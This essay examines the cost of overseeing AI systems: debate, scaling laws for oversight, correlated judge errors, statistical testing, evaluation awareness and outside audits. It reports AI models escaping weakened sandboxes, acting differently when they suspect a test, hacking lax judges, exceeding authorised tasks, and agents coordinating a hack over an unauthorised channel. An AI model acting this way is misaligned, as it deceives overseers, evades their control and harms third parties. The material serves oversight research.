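The factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 attempts, but checking them takes one multiplication. For much larger numbers, finding the factors can be practically impossible while checking stays easy. If most work were this much easier to check than to do, oversight could take little effort however capable the system became.

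*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a checker that could support this hope. Its approval must track the truth, checking must take far fewer resources than producing the work, and a system trained against the checker must not be able to get false claims approved. According to the paper, such checkers exist today only for formal areas such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. It argues that human raters, reward models and AI judges all fail the third condition if the training is intense enough.

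Even when overseers can run a program, they learn only about the behavior someone thought to test. Much of oversight concerns claims that a program has no faults, such as that an agent's code contains nothing harmful. No single test can prove such a claim, although one failed test can disprove it.

On some tasks, models are also better at producing answers than at checking them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes research that found such cases, and notes that self-improvement methods usually assume models are better at checking. Other work it cites shows that this assumption is fragile when the checker makes mistakes.

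### Getting the same judgement for less human time

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes scalable oversight mainly as a way to get judgements of a given quality with less human time. He says people are usually limited by the budget per action, not by their ability to understand what the system did.

He expects the first AI systems that transform the economy to be not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that the danger of an action by such a system would stay hidden if a project spent its whole budget examining that action, but very plausible that it would stay hidden with the budget available for a typical action.

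Suppose a project has $10 million for oversight and its agents take 10 million actions. That is $1 per action, or three minutes of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour. If an engineer needs three hours to find a subtle fault in a code change, AI assistance has to make the review 60 times as fast to stay within budget. If the agents take twice as many actions on the same budget, it has to be 120 times as fast. So even if harder work takes longer to check, oversight doesn't have to cost more, provided that better tools save at least as much time as the harder work adds.

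Shlegeris also distinguishes how many judgements a budget can buy from how long each one takes to arrive. A cheap review that takes a day can hold up an agent waiting for permission, and late labels are less useful for training a system that has changed in the meantime.

### Debate and the size of the human's task

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method meant to save human time by having AI systems find the part of the work that a person should check. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right.

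Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that under certain assumptions the human's part need not grow with the task. In its simplest form, their method has three steps:

1. Debater A does the task and writes out every step.
2. Debater B either accepts the result or points to one step as wrong.
3. A person checks that step, and the answer decides who wins.

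If a legal contract has 5,000 sentences and each takes a minute to check, reading all of it takes 83 hours. In a debate between two AI debaters, a person reads only the one sentence in dispute. A contract ten times as long would take 833 hours to read, but the debate would still need only one sentence. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it saves work for the human judge and also requires little more of the honest debater than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. People judge debates only during training. When the system is in use, the debate still runs, and the operator trusts one debater's output unless the other objects.

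Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. With a million steps, 20 bits say which step B disputes and 3 more are enough to check it. With a billion steps, the total is 33 bits. These are simple logical operations, though, and judging a sentence in a contract takes much more than three bits of information.

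People also disagree, so the 2023 paper includes a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A might estimate that three-quarters of people would find one study seriously flawed. If debater B objects, human raters judge the study, and A loses if the share who find it seriously flawed is too far from A's estimate. The number of human judgements grows with K², where K measures how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the final result. If K stays the same, longer tasks don't need more human judgements.

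That fixed amount can be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Proofs like this rarely optimize their constants, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem alone doesn't show that debate can work with few samples.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires an argument that people could check completely if they had enough time. It does not cover a system that reaches a good answer in a way nobody could follow step by step. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the judge must be right about the disputed step, at least on average. The researchers leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

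An honest debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how one debater can split a problem into parts so that exactly one part is wrong and neither debater can tell which. The person then has no step to check. In the paper's remedy, the second debater estimates how likely each part is to be right instead of naming the wrong one.

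In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can assume they will have two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They give methods that need only one model, provided that a small share of wrong judgements along the way would not change the final answer. A dishonest model then has to give many wrong judgements to change the answer, so a spot check can catch it.

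Suppose a result depends on 10,000 judgements and changes only if at least 1% of them are wrong. If the model has cheated enough to change the result, checking 300 judgements at random has a 95% chance of finding an error. If a single wrong judgement can change the result, that chance falls to 3%. (The full method also has to verify that the model asked the right questions.) Spot checks therefore suit a survey of many studies better than a contract in which one misplaced comma can cost millions.

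### Debates in front of real judges

Experiments with people suggest that debate helps them judge claims, though it leaves many judgements wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was true, did not help.

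Each debate was at most about 600 words long, which takes two and a half minutes to read and costs 80 cents if the judge is paid $20 an hour. The judges still got 42% of the questions wrong. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% but multiplied the cost by the number of judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, found that debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. Both models were already far more accurate than the human judges before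 debate, so they had less room to improve.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker AI judge with programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference, so a developer could omit them to save computing. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before deciding to use a critic.

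The largest training experiment, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

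| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when to stop training, so if a method gets worse after its peak, someone has to keep measuring it. The critic slowed training and needed a limit of up to 150 words, because without one it won on almost every problem by writing at length. This form of debate uses fewer human judgements but more computing, and people still have to design the contest so that the truth tends to win.

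### Assistants that improve with the system

If AI assistants do much of the checking, they may improve as fast as the systems they check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome depends on the capabilities of both sides. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. An overseer with rating E_G succeeds against an adversary with rating E_H with probability

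1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer who is 400 points behind succeeds 9.1% of the time.

The researchers rated each model separately as overseer and as adversary in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge picks the correct side of an argument between two models. In Backdoor Code, a monitor looks for harmful behaviour hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI system from escaping from a company. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once no better play is possible.

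| Game | Success with a general gap of 400 points | Which side gains more from extra capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Adversary |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The researchers' summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. The models listed there span only 274 points, so even the figures for 400 points are projections. The researchers instructed the adversaries to misbehave, and models that misbehave on their own may act differently.

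The success rates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so intermediate overseers are worth adding only in games that already favour the overseer. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable adversary, and each side gains one game point per point of general capability. With a general capability gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Without the advantage, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%.

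Three of the four games support the argument that assistants can keep up, since the overseer gains more than the adversary when both become more capable. Even in the exception, Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. This is evidence against the premise that stronger systems make more convincing mistakes. In all four games, the overseer does better when the capability gap between it and the adversary is smaller, so a developer who upgrades the system without upgrading its monitor should expect worse oversight.

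### Errors that judges share

An assistant as capable as the system it checks may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises.

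When an AI judge shares a model's mistake, it will approve the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was actually right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

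Kim and colleagues found that a judge weaker than the model it judged marked down correct answers to questions that the judge itself got wrong. An old monitor could therefore produce more false positives as the system improves, and people would have to review them.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges classified about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is about

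k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2 votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.5, at eleven times the cost of nine.

The same correlation makes a second monitor less useful. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5% do, which is more than four times what an operator who assumed independence would expect.

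Using judges from different companies does not fully solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels mixing several model families still did worse than independent errors would predict. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that AI judges share training data and methods. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI can create false confidence. Human judges share biases too, but theirs are less likely to match the system's. A company could therefore have people check a sample of the cases where its AI judges agree, as well as those where they disagree.

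### Fewer checks for better-behaved systems

The most direct argument against more scrutiny is that a system with fewer faults needs fewer checks. If each fault still costs $1,000 but faults fall from 1% of actions to 0.01%, the expected loss falls from $10 to 10 cents per action. Spending $1 to review each action then wastes money, even if the review catches every fault. This argument doesn't assume that the work is easy to check, so it could hold even for systems that are expensive to check. But the owner has to know that the fault rate is that low, which is harder to establish if the system can tell when it is being tested.

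Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs. In the READY evaluation, two agents with nearly equal accuracy needed very different amounts of review. The agents answered questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident they were. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for an agent that is right 80% of the time, what matters is whether anyone can identify the wrong 20%.

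Suppose the owner of such an agent needs 95% of its final answers to be right, and that reviewers correct every error they see.

| How well the agent's doubts pick out its errors | Share of work to review |
|---|---|
| Doubts cover all the errors and nothing else | 15% |
| Doubts cover half the errors and nothing else | 55% |
| Doubts are no better than random | 75% |

A more accurate agent can need more review than a less accurate one if its confidence is a worse guide to which answers are wrong. If an agent is 80% accurate and has low confidence in exactly the answers it gets wrong, its owner can reach 95% accuracy by reviewing and correcting 15% of its work. If an upgrade raises the agent's accuracy to 85% but makes it equally confident in every answer, the owner has to review 67% of its work to reach the same target.

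## What it takes to show that a system needs less supervision

An owner who wants to stop reviewing an agent's work needs evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes. The rarer the mistakes are supposed to be, the more trials this takes, because a short test will usually find nothing wrong even with a system that is only fairly reliable. The evidence therefore costs more as systems improve, even if each trial costs the same.

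### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of a fault in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row show no fault is

(1 − p)^n

Testers usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

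p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system completes 3,000 trials without a fault, the 95% upper bound on its fault rate is about 1 in 1,000. The table assumes each trial costs $10, which pays for two people to spend 15 minutes each on a test conversation.

| Upper bound on the fault rate | Clean trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
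| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3 million |

The row an owner needs depends on how much work the system does. An agent that takes 40,000 actions a day could still commit 40 faults a day at a rate of 1 in 1,000. To show that it commits no more than one a day on average, its owner needs 120,000 clean trials, or three days' worth of actions. If the workload grows tenfold, the owner needs 1.2 million trials to show the same thing. The formula for the total bill includes testing in the fixed cost F, but an owner who wants to keep the daily number of faults steady has to increase that part of F in proportion to N.

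Reviewing 5% of those 40,000 actions at three minutes each costs $2,000 a day. A $30,000 test that made the review unnecessary would pay for itself in 15 days. A $3 million test would take more than four years to pay for itself, and a successor would probably have replaced the agent by then.

A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true fault rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a fault. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 58,000. A good system is more likely to pass a test that allows one fault, but that test needs about 4,700 trials to give the same bound, and the tester has to choose it in advance.

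The rule also covers only faults that graders notice. If they catch 39% of faults, as the programmers did with silent faults in the Python experiment, establishing a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 7,700 trials instead of 3,000.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

The classic application dates from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They worked for RAND, an American research organisation, and took human drivers as their benchmark. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the equation above, solved for the number of trials:

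n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving one mile without a fatality. With C at 95%, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and their safety drivers would cost $220 million at $20 an hour.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent claim about injuries takes only about 4 million miles.

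Real cars won't be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%. Testers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer car would have to drive even farther to reach the same number of deaths. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, so developers needed other methods and regulators needed rules that could change with the technology.

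Commercial service produces evidence much faster than testing did. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in early 2026, a fleet covers 275 million miles in 69 weeks, though 8.8 billion would still take 42 years. But passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues for accepting some of that risk, because widespread use would give the cars more miles to learn from, so they would learn faster and become safer sooner. That argument is weaker for a system whose worst fault could do far more damage than a car crash.

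Owners of AI agents can also collect evidence from use. If no faults turn up, an owner who already reviews 2,000 actions a day will have 3,000 clean reviews in a day and a half, and 300,000 in five months. The reviews cost nothing extra, because the owner was paying for them anyway.

### Why capable agents cost more to test

Reviewing a short conversation costs $10. If a person needs a full working day to grade an agent's task, each trial costs $160 at $20 an hour, and the 3,000 trials needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 cost $480,000. The 300,000 trials in the last row of the table would cost $48 million.

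METR rates models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete. In its original data, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the cost of a trial rose in proportion to task length, it would increase eightfold in a year. It probably rises more slowly, because software can grade some long tasks and people can often check work faster than they could do it. But METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, which are harder to grade automatically.

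Once every new model solves a test, its scores no longer distinguish the models, and somebody has to pay for a harder one. For example, a set of tasks that costs $500,000 to write would cost $25,000 per version if it served 20 versions of a model, but $125,000 per version if models solved all the tasks after four. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations are "struggling to build benchmarks fast enough".

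Once a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer can no longer use the easiest argument for light supervision, which is that the model couldn't do serious harm if it tried. The developer then has to show that the model won't do the harm it can do, which is much harder to test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests are not enough, because a model that has learned to please its grader can get them too.

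Faults that appear only in unusual conditions take many random tests to find. Suppose an agent mishandles one task in ten during a network failure, and network failures affect one task in 10,000. The fault therefore appears in one task in 100,000, so a tester who picks tasks at random needs about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who simulates a network failure needs about 30, but testers can only simulate conditions they have thought of.

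A large number of trials can also be misleading if the trials resemble one another. Running 30 different tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 trials but only 30 situations. If an agent succeeds in every trial, the tester can be confident about those 30 tasks. For other situations, the sample size is 30, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 10%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 different situations would give.

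### Models that recognise a test

The reasoning so far depends on a system behaving the same way in tests as in deployment. A system that can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently, and running more of the same tests does not rule this out.

In November 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour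 harder to predict. In the UK institute's tests, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model may break out of its sandbox less often because it behaves better or because it recognises more often when it is being tested. The fall from 39% to 3.1% doesn't show how much each contributed.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of trials. Only the other 4% reveal anything about how it behaves the rest of the time. Of 3,000 trials, that leaves 120, and the upper bound on the fault rate at work is 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Getting back to 0.1% would take 75,000 trials and $750,000. (Real models may be less extreme, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act no differently.)

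The tester also has to know which trials to count, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter a model's internal activity. They can then use steering, which strengthens or weakens particular patterns in that activity. If they weaken the pattern associated with being tested and the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour was partly a response to the test. Steering requires specialists and access to the model itself, so it costs more than sending prompts and reading the answers. The altered model also differs slightly from the one people will use.

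Reviewing a random sample of an agent's real work after it has finished avoids much of the problem, because there is no artificial test for the agent to recognise. This method can't be used before deployment.

### What outside evaluators can see

Developers do most of this testing themselves, and customers and governments have to take the results on trust unless someone independent checks them. The value of an outside check depends heavily on what the reviewers can access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

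Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more ambitious arrangement, in which a team from METR gets access similar to an employee's. The company explained that more powerful models have required stronger safeguards and harder risk assessments, and that it can't publish all the relevant evidence itself.

Giving evaluators better access doesn't necessarily give everyone else better evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Readers still can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR is independent.

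OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Evaluators used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and evaluators can't check those by testing the model alone. An evaluator who stays throughout development costs more than one who comes in for a week at the end.

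### The price of an investigation

Apollo Research gives a July 2026 incident as its example of a fault that a final test could not have caught. OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The hack lasted several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done, and needed AI to analyse the transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had planned to stay two days, but the data had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice.

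According to figures attributed to METR in October 2026, a six-day investigation costs about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for using AI models through a programming interface. A rigorous two-month investigation would reportedly cost over $10 million. At $10 per routine trial, the first sum would pay for about 40,000 trials and the second for more than a million.

In an incident investigation, unlike a routine test, investigators already know that a fault occurred and want to find out how and why, who or what was involved, and whether anything similar has gone unnoticed. Much of the work applies only to that incident, so they can't spread its cost over later models as they could with a set of test tasks. An investigation also doesn't produce an upper bound on the fault rate, because the incident was not a random trial. In the formula, its cost belongs with the faults people find, k·r,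 not with the fixed cost of tests.

Few organisations could pay for many of the larger investigations. *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which would pay for about seven if it spent the money on nothing else. METR also receives access and tokens from AI companies, so its budget doesn't include the full cost.

More limited checks are much cheaper. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The pair found several new vulnerabilities. Two people working for three weeks put in about 240 hours, which would cost $96,000 even at the $400 an hour that AI laboratories pay lawyers.

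### Waiting for the results

Testing takes time as well as money. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Cotra adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, so some of the delay now comes before a model is finished.

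Delaying a release can cost far more than the tests themselves. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, holding it back for 30 days costs $300 million, a hundred times the price of the 300,000 trials needed to show a fault rate below 1 in 100,000. A developer in that position would save money by paying ten times as much per trial to finish a week sooner. The developer loses the full $300 million, but not all of it is a loss to society, since customers may buy an older model or a competitor's instead.

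In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A rule about release dates would not enforce this wait, because developers use their models internally before releasing them.

Human grading limits how much evidence a developer can collect in 60 or 90 days. Grading 300,000 trials at half an hour each takes 150,000 hours, which would require about 290 people working full-time for 90 days, or about 440 for 60 days. Computing is easier to speed up, because a developer can run thousands of trials at once. But if a fault appears only after an agent has worked on a project for four months, running more trials in parallel won't reveal it in 90 days.

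Some employees doubt that testing will be enough. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some of these models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, others want to stop training, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The article reports employees' beliefs rather than measured fault rates, but these employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. If they are right, the developers can't show that their best models need less supervision, because the tests so far suggest the opposite.

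### Getting more from each trial

AI can write and grade tests for very little money. The automated round of 108 chat conversations cost 17 cents. At that rate, 300,000 conversations would cost about $470 instead of $3 million. Even if the automatic grader caught only half the faults, doubling the number of trials would make up for it at almost no expense. More trials would not help with kinds of faults that the grader never catches, and such faults are likely when the grader and the system share blind spots.

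Varying a good test is also much easier than inventing a new one. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. For now, automation mostly reduces the work of repeating tests, and people still have to decide what is worth testing.

Testers can also concentrate on the cases where a fault is possible. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions can delete or send something, and the other 99% can do no harm because the agent lacks the necessary permissions. If 3,000 trials of the risky actions reveal no faults, at most about 1 in 1,000 risky actions is faulty, which is 1 in 100,000 of all actions. These trials cost the owner $30,000, while getting the same result from randomly chosen actions would cost $3 million. If some of the other 99% can do damage after all, the owner needs separate evidence about those, and most of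 the saving disappears.

Testers can sometimes estimate how likely a language model is to make a rare error without waiting for the error to happen. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a tester with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular dangerous command in a given situation. If the probability is one in a million, the calculation takes one run, while a tester would need about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. The method works best for a short, specific output. An agent can do the same damage with many different commands, and may reason for thousands of tokens before choosing one, which makes the total probability much harder to calculate.

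Reusing a test on the next version saves the work of writing a new one, but each reuse makes the result a little less trustworthy, because the test may leak into the training data or developers may keep adjusting the model until it passes. Developers can slow this loss of trust by keeping some of the tasks secret and using them rarely.

### When evidence carries over to the next version

A new version of a system normally needs its own clean record. Mythos 5 broke out of the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, so the earlier figure would have been a very poor estimate of the later one. This change was an improvement, but a new version can also do worse, so an owner who assumes that a good result will carry over is taking a risk.

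Sometimes an owner can show that two versions are nearly the same. Suppose software replays 150,000 recorded decisions on both versions and finds that they choose different actions in 2% of cases, or 3,000. People then review only the new version's actions in those cases. If they find no faults, the rule of three says that at most about 1 in 1,000 of the differing actions is faulty. Switching versions therefore adds at most

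2% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 50,000

to the fault rate. Reviewing 3,000 actions costs $30,000, whereas reviewing all 150,000 would cost $1.5 million. The comparison has to cover the same sort of work that the new version will do, so it gives no information about new tasks or tools. It also suits single decisions better than long projects, because two runs can differ completely after the first different action.

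Changes outside the model matter too. When the UK's AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for requests in general, in six hours. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so there was no independent evidence that the fix worked.

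A known fault is more useful for checking later versions than a test that found no faults. Testers can try the same jailbreak on every new version for a few cents. If it works, they know for certain that the new version still has the fault, but if it fails, they know only that this particular attack no longer works.

Evidence about a whole company also goes out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. As summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it found that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. New models, monitors or working practices could change that finding in either direction. If a thorough assessment costs $10 million and stays valid for a year, it costs about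 $27,000 for each day it is valid. If a new model makes it obsolete after three months, the cost rises to about $110,000 a day.

Evidence is most likely to carry over from one version of a system to the next when the change can't plausibly affect the fault in question. Developers don't need to retest how an agent handles payments after changing the colour scheme of its interface. They may need to after further training, even if it was meant to improve something else, because they can't yet predict all of its effects on a model's behaviour.

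### Relaxing inspection step by step

Owners can reduce inspection after a run of clean results and increase it again when a fault appears, without first running a huge test. In 1943, Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published such a rule for factories. Inspectors check every item until i items in a row pass, then check only a random fraction f. As soon as they find a fault, they go back to checking everything.

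If faults are independent and occur at a rate p, the average share of items that inspectors check is

f / (f + (1 − f)·(1 − p)^i)

This share is q in the formula for the total bill, and it changes automatically with the system's fault rate. The table shows what happens if an agent's owner starts checking only 5% of actions after 100 clean ones, assuming reviewers catch every fault in the actions they check.

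| Fault rate | Share of actions reviewed | Faults that escape, per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 94 |
| 1% | 12.6% | 874 |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1,504 |
| 5% | 89.9% | 506 |

The amount of review adjusts to the agent's fault rate, from little for a good agent to almost constant for a bad one, without anyone having to decide that an agent is bad. With these settings, undetected faults never exceed about 1.5% of actions on average, whatever the agent's fault rate. An owner who needs a lower limit can require a longer clean run or check a larger share of actions afterwards.

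A run of 100 clean actions shows only that an agent's fault rate is probably below 3%, and an agent with a 1% fault rate has a 37% chance of producing such a run. Most of the protection comes from continuing to check 5% of actions and responding to any faults found. Sampling suits only reversible faults, so the owner should keep reviewing every irreversible action, however long the clean run has been.

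Dodge's rule was for machines, which don't respond to being inspected less often, but a capable agent might work out that inspection has become rare and behave differently. If the owner picks which actions to check at random after the agent has taken them, the agent can't tell which ones people will check, but it can still learn that they check only one in twenty. The owner also has to restart the count of clean actions for each new version, unless there is good evidence that the old record still applies. With an upgrade every 10,000 actions and a required clean run of 3,000, people would review at least 30% of the work even if the agent never made a mistake.

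## What it costs to correct a fault

Returning to full inspection after a fault limits the damage, but someone still has to correct the system. In the formula for the total bill, each of the k faults that people find costs r to correct, and r depends heavily on where they make the correction. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large model.

| Where people make the correction | What they must redo | Time | What may break |
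|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The whole training run, if the model has already learned from the data | Weeks or months | Useful knowledge that disappears with the harmful text |
| Later training | A short training run and the tests | Minutes to days of computing, sometimes months of research | Other behaviour, while the fault survives in untested situations |
| Instructions | A few lines of text | Minutes | The correction itself, if someone removes the text |
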